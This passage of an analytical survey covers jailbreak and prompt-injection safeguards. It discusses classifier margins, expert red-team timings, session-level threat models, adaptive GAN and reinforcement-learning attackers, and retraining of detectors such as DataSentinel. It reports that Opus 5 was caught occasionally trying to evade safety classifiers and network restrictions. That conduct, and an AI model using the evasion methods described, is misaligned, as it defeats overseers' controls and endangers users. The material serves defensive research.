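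The company chose a stricter setting for Claude Fable 5, another 2026 model. In a post about its safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. It widened this margin for Fable 5 compared with earlier models, expecting more false positives. Anthropic says its own staff, the US and British governments and private organisations attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It also says many users complained about overly broad safeguards.

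The classifiers are one of several controls. A document on the safeguards for Anthropic's more capable models describes bounties for people who report universal jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Anthropic also exempts some users from the classifiers after checking their organisation and its security by hand. These exemptions help researchers whose legitimate work looks dangerous, but they also give attackers a reason to steal vetted accounts.

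Monitoring after the fact can also catch unexpected behaviour. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that it caught the model itself occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. These attempts, together with rarer attempts to access services illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a similar reason for using several layers: if one fails, another may prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. Much of the post is about containing the company's own models during training. It says OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, and relies more on controls around the model as access widens.

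### How long expert testers need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by timing how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the experts had found one for every system they had tested.

The time they needed varied widely. For biological weapons questions, they beat one leading system in 10 minutes and another, released six months later, in just over seven hours. Supporters of maintained classifiers often have this kind of gain in mind. The institute attributes progress in this area to extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

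But the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the fast result came from a weakness that was already public. Testers needed far longer when they had to invent an attack. The seven hours therefore measure how long the first person to succeed had to work. Anyone who later obtains the finished jailbreak can skip that work until the operator fixes the weakness.

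Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the institute gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the models in a public competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the developer's effort matters more than the model's intelligence.

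Tests from 2026 suggest that experts can still jailbreak models within a working day. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI mitigated the attacks reported to it. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

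Automation weakens the argument from expert hours, because a program can run overnight and repeat the attack after an update. It weakens the argument from visibility less if the program has to send many prompts to the operator's own service.

### What a benchmark leaves out

A static test set treats each prompt separately, but an operator sees who sent it and what that person sent before. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) built a threat model around this difference. They work at Lakera, the company that runs the password game from the GAN experiment.

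Their model, D-SEC, has three actors: a developer who chooses the defence, an attacker and an ordinary user. Attackers and users interact with the chatbot in sessions, and can use the feedback from each prompt, such as a reply or a refusal, to write the next one.

Pfister and colleagues measure security by the attacker failure rate, which is the share of attackers who never find a prompt that works. They measure usefulness by the session completion rate, the share of ordinary sessions that finish without a block. The developer tries to make a weighted average as large as possible:

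*V = (1 − λ) · Q + λ · R*

Here *Q* is security, *R* is usefulness and *λ* is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. Suppose a strict defence stops 90% of attackers and lets 80% of ordinary sessions finish, while a lenient one stops 70% of attackers and lets 98% of ordinary sessions finish. With *λ* at 0.5, the strict defence scores 0.85 and the lenient one 0.84, which is almost equal. With *λ* at 0.8, the lenient defence scores higher, at 0.92 to the strict one's 0.82.

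Counting attackers instead of prompts changes how strong a filter looks. Suppose each of an attacker's prompts has a 2% chance of working and a 60% chance of raising a flag, and otherwise fails without a flag. The attack success rate on a benchmark would be 2%, but an attacker who can send 50 prompts has about a 64% chance of at least one success. If the operator ends the session at the third flag, that chance falls to about 9% with the same filter.

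Pfister and colleagues tested this idea on a version of the game that randomly assigned players to different defences and OpenAI models. It collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in autumn 2024. They found that ending a session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the separate defences, because most of these players had already set off the filter several times before writing a prompt that worked.

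Real attackers would adapt to the rule. The players had no reason to avoid flags, because the game didn't end when they collected three. A banned attacker may open another account. The estimate of how much the rule would affect ordinary users is also uncertain. Pfister and colleagues built long user sessions by drawing harmless prompts at random, but real false positives probably cluster among certain users. A toxicologist might set off a chemical weapons filter three times in a morning, while most people never set it off.

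The same data also support combining defences and giving the chatbot a narrow job. Only 14.5% of the attacks in one test triggered all three basic defences, so combining them caught more. Players also solved fewer levels when the chatbot's job was narrow. With GPT-3.5, they solved an average of 1.95 levels against a general assistant and 1.27 against a program that only summarised text. A chatbot that answers questions about train tickets can refuse many requests that a general assistant has to allow.

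### Hiding verdicts, closing accounts and fixing jailbreaks

Operators can easily withhold the classifier's score, but hiding the verdict is harder because a refusal is visible. An operator could quietly give a worse answer instead of refusing, but honest users would then get worse answers without knowing why. Fable 5 had an invisible safeguard of this general kind against its use in developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that false positives might rise while it refined the classifiers.

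Limits on queries and flags would have greatly changed Anthropic's trials. Sharma and colleagues counted a participant as active only after at least 15 queries and three blocks, so a three-flag rule would have shut out each of the 183 active participants at least once. In the 2026 trial of the final system, attackers averaged about 114 attempts per hour. At that rate, the 30 hours behind the one high-risk vulnerability amount to about 3,400 attempts. Anyone making that many attempts on a public service would have to avoid notice or spread them over many accounts.

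How well suspending a user works depends on whether the operator can recognise the same person again. In June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. A company that can't check a customer's nationality may also struggle to tell whether a new customer is an old one using another name. Anthropic could still withdraw a model worldwide, which is the strongest control an operator has.

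Someone also has to decide which reported jailbreaks need an urgent fix. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale rates each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Capability gain matters most, and a jailbreak that only gives people what they could already get elsewhere scores zero on it, even if it embarrasses the company. The forum is still taking comments on the draft and advises against relying on it yet.

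### Who measures the protection

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from companies that sell the protected models. Anthropic's staff wrote both papers on Constitutional Classifiers, set the thresholds and designed the grading. They also left out some details to keep the system secure, which is reasonable but makes the results harder to check. The claim that Fable 5's safeguards beat those of every earlier model also comes from Anthropic.

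Outside tests support part of the case. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, whereas Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions, so the results are better evidence of a difference between companies than four separate system cards would be.

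GPT-5.6 withstood the attacks in this test, even though AISI had broken it repeatedly before launch. OpenAI's fixes may have worked, or AISI's experts may have been more skilled or had better access than the testers here. Withstanding a test means that a particular group of testers failed to break the model with the effort they made.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another independent test, an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including under common adversarial techniques. Customers can use it to compare models on equal terms. But resistance to common techniques is weak evidence of whether a model would withstand an expert who spends seven hours on a new one, or of how quickly the company would notice.

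### Models that anyone can download

The operator's controls don't apply to open-weight models, because people can run them on their own machines. The user can switch off a separate classifier and cheaply train away the model's refusals. Nobody counts the queries, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A business that adds a downloaded filter such as PromptGuard to its own chatbot is in a better position, but it has to build its own monitoring and update the filter itself.

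An attacker can also choose the least-defended model that is capable enough for the job. If Gemini 3.1 Pro could help with a particular attack, Fable 5's stronger classifiers wouldn't protect anyone from an attacker willing to spend $300 on Gemini. Stronger classifiers would still help when only the better-defended model has the dangerous ability.

AISI accepts this and argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give defenders time. It calls this an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can easily use it. Its December 2025 report cited outside estimates that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap persists, defenders have roughly that long to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on dangerous materials before an open model with no operator can do the same things.

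## Whether GAN results tell us about adaptive attackers

The GANs in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* imitated old attacks and were not trained on PromptGuard's outputs, so we can learn very little about adaptive attackers from their failure against it. MalGAN is more informative because it learned from a classifier's outputs, but it altered lists of program features, and prompts are harder to alter usefully. Most of what researchers know about adaptive attacks on language models comes from other methods.

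### Why imitation leaves the detection rate alone

Suppose a generator writes prompt *x* with probability *p_G(x)*, and let *f(x)* be 1 if a classifier flags the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The detection rate on the generator's output is a sum over all possible prompts:

*detection rate = Σ p_G(x) · f(x)*

The sum for the collection of old attacks is the same, with *p_data* in place of *p_G*. If the generator imitates the collection perfectly, the two probabilities are equal for every prompt, so the two sums are equal whatever *f* is. Every classifier therefore flags the generator's output at the same rate as the old attacks.

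Real generators make errors, but the size of the errors limits how much the detection rates can differ. If changing 5% of a generator's output would make it match the collection, any classifier's detection rates on the two can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

PromptGuard detected 99.16% of human prompts and 99.19% of RelGAN's, a difference of one or two prompts in 5,000, which is well within chance. We would expect such similar rates if RelGAN imitated human prompts well, but they don't prove that it did, since a classifier that flagged everything would also give matching rates.

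RelGAN can't have been a perfect imitator, because the same argument applies to attack success. If *f(x)* is the probability that a prompt makes GPT-4o leak the password, perfect imitation would give equal success rates, but human prompts succeeded more than 20% of the time and RelGAN's only 9%. So at least about a tenth of RelGAN's output must have been wrong, although with 200 prompts from each source the true figure could be several points lower. These errors halved RelGAN's success rate against GPT-4o and didn't help its prompts get past PromptGuard.

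Imitation training also tends to undo any evasion that arises by accident. Prompts that PromptGuard misses make up 0.84% of the human collection. Suppose they came to make up 5% of RelGAN's output. The discriminator gets no signal from PromptGuard, but it could still learn that these prompts are more common in RelGAN's output than in the human collection. Its best score for them would be 0.84 / (0.84 + 5), or about 0.14, and that low score would push the generator to produce fewer of them.

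Llama's prompts got past PromptGuard about seven times as often as the human ones, although Llama also learned only by imitation. The difference may come from the text Llama learned from before it saw any attacks. About 8 in every 1,000 of RelGAN's prompts and 62 in every 1,000 of Llama's would get past. An attacker can benefit from Llama's higher rate, but generating more prompts with either model wouldn't increase the share that get through. An adaptive attacker does increase that share.

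### Why MalGAN's result may not carry over to prompts

Hu and Tan attribute MalGAN's success to its generator's freedom to produce programs very different from the detector's training data. A detector works well on programs that resemble that data. In a GAN trained to imitate its data, the discriminator would penalise output that differed so much.

MalGAN could change the detector's input so freely because it only adds features and keeps all the original ones. Hu and Tan assume that the added functions don't affect what the program does, since a program can list a function without ever using it. No text generator has a similar guarantee that its changes will preserve a prompt's effect.

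The classifier and the chatbot receive the same prompt, so text added to influence the classifier may also change what the chatbot does. No simple operation on words guarantees that the changed prompt still makes the original request. If a text generator is rewarded only when the classifier labels its text harmless, the easiest way to get the reward is to write text that is actually harmless.

A prompt that gets past the classifier must also work on the chatbot. Suppose 1% of an attacker's prompts get past the classifier and 20% of those work, for an overall success rate of 0.2%. Evasion training might raise the share that get past to 90%. But if the rewording also cut the share of those that work to 0.2%, the overall rate would fall slightly, to 0.18%.

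The attack in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2018) depends on being able to add system calls to a malicious program without breaking it. It used SeqGAN to imitate the call sequences of harmless programs and added the results to malicious ones, which worked better than adding random calls. The imitation argument suggests why, since a classifier flags a perfect copy of harmless data only at its false positive rate. But a perfect copy of a harmless prompt is itself harmless, so an attacker has no use for it on its own.

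A text classifier is also much more complicated to copy. MalGAN's substitute model had about 41,000 weights and took 160 yes-or-no features as input. The PromptGuard model in the GAN experiment has about 86 million weights, and its output can depend on word order. An attacker who can download the classifier doesn't need a substitute, but copying one that can't be downloaded would probably take many more classifier outputs than MalGAN used.

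Li and colleagues trained CAVGAN on a language model's internal representations. It is an example of evasion training against a language model, but it doesn't show whether a GAN could do the same with text.

### Text GANs and ordinary language models

To attack a chatbot through a filter, a GAN would also have to write well enough to keep the request's meaning intact. Early text GANs wrote worse than ordinary language models, and some of their apparent advantages came from how researchers measured them.

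In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this by changing the temperature, a setting anyone can adjust after training. The model divides each word's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours likely words, so the text becomes more fluent but less varied. On the artificial sequences from the SeqGAN paper, where lower scores are better, an ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 and 5.50 at 0.4. SeqGAN had scored 8.74, and RelGAN later scored 6.68.

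The ordinary model scores 5.50, better than the 5.75 for the source's own sequences. This is possible only because the measure ignores variety, so a model can do very well by repeating a few likely sequences. A GAN's lead over ordinary training on this measure may therefore reflect narrower output more than better writing.

Caccia and colleagues then compared both quality and variety across a range of temperatures. They tried 300 settings for their own GAN and a sixth as many for the ordinary model. The ordinary model still had the better combination throughout, both on the artificial sequences and on news text. The GAN's variety dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs had a lot of ordinary training first and made very small changes during adversarial training.

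Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, measured how well SeqGAN predicts the next character of Wikipedia text. The unit is bits per character, and fewer bits mean better predictions:

| Model | Bits per character | Typical probability given to the correct character |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary language model | 1.19 | 44% |
| SeqGAN before adversarial training | 1.85 | 28% |
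| SeqGAN after adversarial training | 1.99 | 25% |
| Guessing at random | 4.75 | 4% |

This test favours ordinary models because it gives the generator the correct preceding text, which is how ordinary models are trained. GANs should have the advantage when a model has to continue from its own mistakes. But the comparison between the two versions of SeqGAN suggests that adversarial training made this generator worse at modelling the text. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) also found that adversarial training consistently hurt performance.

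These older results suggest that Rashid and colleagues' generators might have produced equally good attacks before adversarial training. If so, that training added nothing to the threat.

Later findings are mixed. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap, but its generator still predicted real text less well than an ordinary model. *Can the Transformer Be Used as a Drop-in Replacement for RNNs* (2021) tried replacing the generator's recurrent network with a transformer, which led to total mode collapse. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) points out that GANs are most useful where a model can't easily calculate how probable an example is. Language models can calculate this, so a discriminator is less useful for them.

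The more successful attempts used large pretrained language models. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) used one as the discriminator and reported better quality and variety than with ordinary training. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write answers that a discriminator couldn't tell from those of GPT-5-Chat. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model beat one trained in the ordinary way on GPT-5-Chat's answers and came close to GPT-5-Chat itself. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reuses some of the student model's older answers to make the discriminator's feedback steadier.

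Adversarial training no longer always makes text worse, although the small GANs in the password experiment are much closer to the 2018 systems than to the newer ones. The newer systems still learn by imitation, so if Chi and colleagues' model matched GPT-5-Chat perfectly, every safety classifier would flag the two models' answers at the same rate.

### What adapts to a defence in current research

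In current research, the attacker is often a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues trained theirs with GRPO, which compares the reward for each attempt at a task with the average for several attempts. If four attempts earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.3, so training makes the last one more likely and the other three less likely.

SeqGAN's update belongs to the same family of methods, since it also makes word choices that lead to high rewards more likely. But SeqGAN's reward measures how closely a sentence resembles the training data, while Nasr and colleagues' reward measures how well a prompt worked against the defence. A generator can be trained with either reward, so an attack that uses a GAN may or may not be adaptive.

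Nasr and colleagues used this attacker mostly on defences other than safety classifiers. It succeeded 98% of the time against one that adds a protective instruction to the prompt, and every time against two that train the chatbot itself. It also got past Data Sentinel, a detector prepared for adaptive attacks by minimax training, the kind of contest a GAN uses. For the four filters, they used the search program instead, which adapts without training a generator.

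Some researchers train the defence at the same time. The closest modern equivalent of a GAN with a safety classifier as its discriminator comes from Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. Their generator is a language model that takes an example with a known label, harmful or harmless, and writes a new version that should keep the label. Its reward is

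*reward = −log(probability the classifier gives to the correct label)*

The generator's reward is 0.05 if the classifier gives a harmful prompt a 95% chance of being harmful, and 2.30 if it gives the prompt only a 10% chance. A penalty keeps the generator close to the language model it started from. The classifier then retrains on the examples it got wrong.

Deng and colleagues also work out the best generator for a fixed classifier. It writes each text with a probability proportional to

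*p_start(x) · (1 / p_correct(x))^(1/β)*

Here *p_start* is the probability under the original language model, *p_correct* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. When *β* is 1, the probability of a text with a *p_correct* of 0.10, relative to that of a text with 0.95, is 9.5 times what it was under the original model. The safety classifier's output is a term in this formula, but not in the formula for the original GAN's ideal generator, *p_G = p_data*.

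The generator can still earn reward by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. The classifier is then right to call it harmless, but the reward counts this as a mistake. To keep the labels correct, Deng and colleagues use separate instructions for harmful and harmless examples, and some filtering. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which trains a Chinese-language classifier in a similar way, sorts each generated example by its true label, the classifier's prediction and a quality score. Deng and colleagues' reward doesn't depend on whether a chatbot would answer the request. This may not matter to a defender, since a filter should flag a harmful request even if the chatbot would refuse it, but an attacker needs the chatbot to answer.

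In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), both sides are language models. The attacker writes several tasks, the defender attempts each one several times, and the attacker's reward for a task is the negative of the defender's average reward. The table compares these systems with the GANs:

| System | What the generator is rewarded for | Discriminator | The defence during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelGAN on old attacks | Resembling old attacks | Learns to tell generated attacks from old ones | Absent |
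| MalGAN | A low score from the substitute model | Learns to copy the detector's verdicts | Fixed |
| Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker | Success against the defence | None | Fixed |
| Deng and colleagues | The classifier's mistakes | The safety classifier itself | Retrained every round |
| *AgentSafeEvo* | Poor results for the defender | None | Trained alongside the attacker |

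RelGAN trains its generator against a discriminator that is discarded afterwards, and the filter that the prompts eventually face plays no part in training. The process can look like a contest with an adapting defence because the discriminator changes throughout training.

These systems still use imitation to prepare the attacker. *MAGIC* (2026) first trains its attacker to imitate a pool of attacks, because an ordinary Llama model often refused to write them, and only then trains it against a defender. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) also begins with known jailbreak strategies, so that the attacker doesn't waste its early attempts on trivial ones. We may therefore learn something from imitation GANs about an adaptive attacker's starting point, but not about how far it can get.

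The benefit of the later training is less clear. *FORK* (2026) trains an attacker and a guardrail in turn, and tests saved versions of each against each other. Each new attacker succeeded slightly more often than the previous one against the guardrail it had just trained on, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. With only 65 test cases, a 1.6-point gain is about one extra success, and *FORK* also used these cases for training. The attackers had five attempts per case and could learn from each refusal, so even the earliest version was adapting within a conversation.

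### An experiment that could settle the question

For a direct test, researchers could train one text GAN on old attacks in the ordinary way, then make two copies. One copy would continue imitation training, while the other would learn from the verdicts of a fixed safety classifier. The password game would be a good setting because success is easy to check and the secret is harmless.

Both copies should get the same number of verdicts from the classifier. Otherwise, evasion training might seem better just because it had used the classifier more. Imitation training doesn't need any verdicts, so that copy could use all of them to screen finished prompts. With 100,000 verdicts and RelGAN's miss rate of 0.81%, it would find about 810 prompts that get past the classifier. If the evasion-trained copy used 90,000 verdicts for training and 10,000 for screening, it would find more only if over 8.1%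 of its finished prompts got past.

People who don't know which copy generated a prompt should then check whether it is still a request for the password, and the researchers should test the prompt on the chatbot behind the filter. They should count nearly identical prompts as one success, in case a generator has collapsed. They also need the control that the J-SeqGAN study lacked, in which random words of similar length replace the GAN's output.

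The researchers should also report the classifier's false positive rate, including on harmless messages about passwords. The samples have to be much larger than the 50 prompts per generator in the Gandalf test. To reliably tell a 1% success rate from a 2% one, the researchers would need about 2,300 prompts from each copy.

If the evasion-trained copy got many more working prompts through, the existing GAN results would understate what a small generator can do. If its prompts passed the filter but no longer worked on the chatbot, the likely reason would be the difficulty of preserving meaning. If neither happened, the GAN might be too weak to learn from the verdicts. A third copy, trained on the same verdicts by reinforcement learning without a discriminator, would help show whether the GAN was the problem.

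Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Rashid and colleagues tested imitation using text, and Hu and Tan's evasion test did not involve text. Deng and colleagues combined text with a classifier's verdicts, but they used a large language model as the generator, retrained the classifier every round and aimed to build a better filter.

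## Whether retraining can keep pace with new attacks

Companies retrain their safety classifiers when attackers get past them. Retraining usually works against the attacks a company has already collected, but it's less clear whether it helps against whatever the same attackers try next.

### The retraining cycle

An operator first has to notice that attacks are getting through. This is hard because a prompt that passes the filter isn't flagged, so the operator depends on bounty reports or later reviews of conversations. People or another model then label the collected prompts. The operator retrains the classifier, checks that it doesn't block too many ordinary messages, and releases it.

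The attack keeps working until the release. Suppose the operator releases a fix *D* days after an attack first succeeds, and the attacker then needs *A* days to find a new one. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working attack is

*D / (A + D)*

If the operator takes 14 days to retrain and the attacker takes one day to find a new attack, the attacker has a working attack 93% of the time. If both take one day, the share falls to 50%. If the attacker needs 14 days and the operator one, it is 7%. These figures assume a single attacker who starts searching after each update. An attacker who keeps attacks in reserve could have a working one all the time.

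Hu and Tan expect antivirus companies to fall behind attackers even if they retrain their detectors. Collecting and labelling enough samples takes a long time, and the malware spreads in the meantime. Once the company releases an update, attackers can get a copy and immediately start looking for ways to evade it. The operator of a hosted chatbot is better placed to keep up, because it can update its filter without giving anyone a copy and can search its own logs for attacks.

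### Ten rounds with MalGAN

Hu and Tan's random forest at first caught less than 1% of MalGAN's altered malware. After they retrained it on those programs, it caught 100% of them, in both the training and the test data. They then retrained MalGAN against the updated detector, and the detection rate fell to 0%. They alternated the two steps ten times and got the same result every time.

MalGAN needed about 40 passes through its malware to beat the original detector, but it beat each updated one within a single pass. If the collection was the same size as before, a pass takes about 108,000 verdicts, roughly 32,000 of them on altered malware and the rest on harmless programs.

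Such extreme swings suggest that each version of MalGAN altered programs in a recognisable way. The detector could learn that pattern easily, but learning it didn't help the detector with the next pattern. Hu and Tan don't say whether the detector kept training on samples from earlier rounds. If it didn't, MalGAN could have returned to a pattern the detector no longer recognised.

They also don't report a false positive rate for the retrained detector, so the experiment is better evidence that the attacker can recover than that the defender can.

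MalGAN only adds features to a program, so it can't evade a detector whose maliciousness score never falls when a program gains a feature. Such a detector might make more mistakes on ordinary programs, but it wouldn't need retraining against this attack. No equally simple rule exists for prompts, because an attacker can rewrite any part of one.

### Retraining a prompt filter

Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Attacks with Pruning*, tried retraining on prompts. Their attack program, GAP, uses one language model to write jailbreaks and another to score them, and extends an older program called TAP. They used GAP to produce 1,079 jailbreaks, added 1,087 harmless prompts, and retrained Meta's PromptGuard on 70% of the total. The table shows detection rates for the original and retrained filters on prompts from several sources:

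| Source of the test prompts | Original PromptGuard | Retrained PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 50% | 68% |
| GPTFuzzer, an older attack program | 100% | 100% |
| GCG, a gradient attack | 99% | 100% |
| TAP | 22% | 66% |
| GAP | 16% | 70% |

The test started from 50 harmful requests. With one GAP prompt for each, the rise from 16% to 70% means 35 detections instead of 8, a difference far too large to be chance. Still, 70% is not high for a classifier tested on prompts from the same program that produced its training data. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 64% of both the TAP and the GAP prompts without this retraining.

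The test also doesn't cover how attackers might adapt to the retrained filter. TAP and GAP revise their prompts based on a chatbot's responses, without feedback from PromptGuard. Schwartz and colleagues don't report running either program against the retrained filter. Their test therefore covers the step at which Hu and Tan's detector reached 100%, but not the later step at which it fell back to zero.

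There is no false positive rate for this test, but the paper gives one for three other test sets:

| Test set | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | Harmless prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GAP jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 64.6% → 86.1% | 96.2% → 4.7% |
| ToxicChat | 14.0% → 88.4% | 95.0% → 6.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.2% → 59.4% | 43.6% → 56.1% |

On the OpenAI set, the retrained filter flagged harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. Some of its extra detections came from flagging more prompts overall.

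The figures for the original filter look wrong. On ToxicChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, it flagged 95% of the harmless prompts and only 14% of the harmful ones. With its labels reversed, it would catch 86% of the harmful prompts and flag 5% of the harmless ones, which is about as good as the retrained filter. Reversing the labels on the OpenAI set also gives almost exactly the retrained filter's results (60.8% and 56.4%).

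The researchers may have misread the original filter's labels in these tests. If so, retraining achieved almost nothing on the two public collections, but it still raised detection of GAP's own prompts from 35.4% to 86.1%. Any such mistake probably doesn't affect the first table, since the original filter caught nearly all the GPTFuzzer and GCG prompts there.

### Training a classifier against a simulated attacker

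A company doesn't have to wait for real attacks, because it can also retrain its classifier on attacks from a generator of its own. Deng and colleagues describe their version, DuoGuard, as a game with a single objective:

*min over classifier, max over generator: E[−log p_correct(x)] − β · K*

*K* measures how far the generator has moved from the language model it started as. The game provably has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone, and alternating updates provably lead to it if *β* has a suitable value.

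The proof allows each side to choose any probability distribution, which real networks can't do. Because of the penalty *K*, even at the equilibrium the classifier is trained to handle only attacks that the generator can produce at a reasonable penalty. A real attacker faces no such penalty and could use text that the generator would almost never produce.

The generator produces eight versions of each example. Those the classifier gets wrong are added to a training set that also keeps all the earlier examples. The classifier is then retrained from scratch on the whole set, which should make it less likely to lose the ability to detect old attacks.

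The resulting classifier has half a billion weights and averaged an F1 score of 74.9 on six English test sets. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion weights, averaged 63.4 but did better on two of the six sets.

After the first round, the largest gains were in French, Spanish and German. These languages made up less than a fifth of the original two million examples but nearly nine tenths of the first generated batch. The generator therefore seems to have helped mainly by filling gaps in the training data. All six test sets are static, so the results don't show whether a generator that kept training could still beat the finished classifier.

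### DataSentinel

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained a detector for prompt injection in a similar way. The detector is a language model that is told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, such as a web page that an assistant is about to read. If the page contains an injected instruction, the model may follow it and fail to repeat the key, and the software then flags the page. They deliberately trained the model to follow injected instructions easily, because a model that ignored them would never raise a flag.

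Let *a* be the detector's error in repeating the key when the text contains an attack, and *c* its error on clean text. Let *t* be the chatbot's error on the task the attacker wants it to do. The two sides then have these goals:

*attacker: make −a − α·t as large as possible*

*detector: make −a + β·c as small as possible*

With *α* set to 1, an attack with an *a* of 0.1 and a *t* of 0.2 scores −0.3. An attack that evades the detector perfectly but doesn't work on the chatbot, with an *a* of 0 and a *t* of 3, scores lower, at −3. The simulated attacker therefore has to produce attacks that work, which Deng and colleagues' generator doesn't have to do.

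Training DataSentinel took three rounds and about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $0.90 to rent. In the main tests, it missed at most 7% of the attacks from nine existing methods and flagged almost no clean text.

Liu and colleagues also trained a plain classifier against a simulated attacker. The table averages their results over seven kinds of task, with one of the strongest existing attacks:

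| Detector | Simulated attacker in training | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | No | 72% | 34% |
| Plain classifier | Yes | 53% | 29% |
| Secret-key test with an ordinary model | No | 7% | 9% |
| DataSentinel | Yes | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Training with a simulated attacker improved the plain classifier, but the classifier remained unusable. An ordinary model with a secret key did far better without any training, so most of DataSentinel's advantage over the plain classifier probably comes from the key. The simulated attacker made more difference against adaptive attacks, where a version of DataSentinel trained without one did much worse.

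The full version missed at most 6% of adaptive attacks on six of the seven kinds of task. The exception was sentiment analysis, judging whether a text is positive or negative. When the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis, DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks. Liu and colleagues explain that such an attacker only has to change the answer and doesn't need to inject a new instruction. They conclude that the detector remains highly effective as long as the attacker's task differs from the user's.

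Nasr and colleagues tested that condition using sentiment analysis and spam detection, with one as the user's task and the other as the attacker's. Their reinforcement-learning attacker got past DataSentinel in every case. The chatbot did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

The likely reason is that the simulated attacker was too limited. To save computation, Liu and colleagues let it change only one short string, which had to be the same for every example, and they acknowledge this may have weakened it. Nasr and colleagues' attacker was a language model that could write any text. Nasr and colleagues don't report retraining DataSentinel on their attacks. At $0.90 a run, the cost would hardly matter, but the defender would first need a simulated attacker as capable as theirs or a supply of real attacks.

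### Many examples of a few strategies

A stronger simulated attacker can still produce poor training data if its attacks are repetitive. He et al. looked for this problem in an AI agent built on a small language model. They trained the model itself to resist injections instead of adding a separate filter, but a filter trained on the same attacks could have the same problem.

Researchers added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to an existing collection. The attacker earned a reward whenever an attack worked, so once it had found a successful approach, the reward did little to push it toward others. Its output clustered around two templates, much like mode collapse in a GAN.

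After training, the agent resisted attacks like those in its training data better, but one family of attacks that it had not seen became more successful, rising from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues conclude that the training failed to improve robustness against unseen strategies. Their averages are more favourable:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of unseen static attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% |
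| Success of an adaptive search attack | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 61.9% | 49.5% |

Training on a narrow set of attacks reduced attack success on average, including against an attacker who adapted, but the improvement was uneven. The agent also completed a fifth fewer ordinary tasks. Some of the drop in attack success may have occurred because the agent became worse at following instructions in general, including an attacker's.

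He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for using strategies it had not used before. A language model described the strategy behind each attack, and a program measured how well a list of known strategies accounted for it. They divided training into 50-step phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested each defender on an unseen family of attacks.

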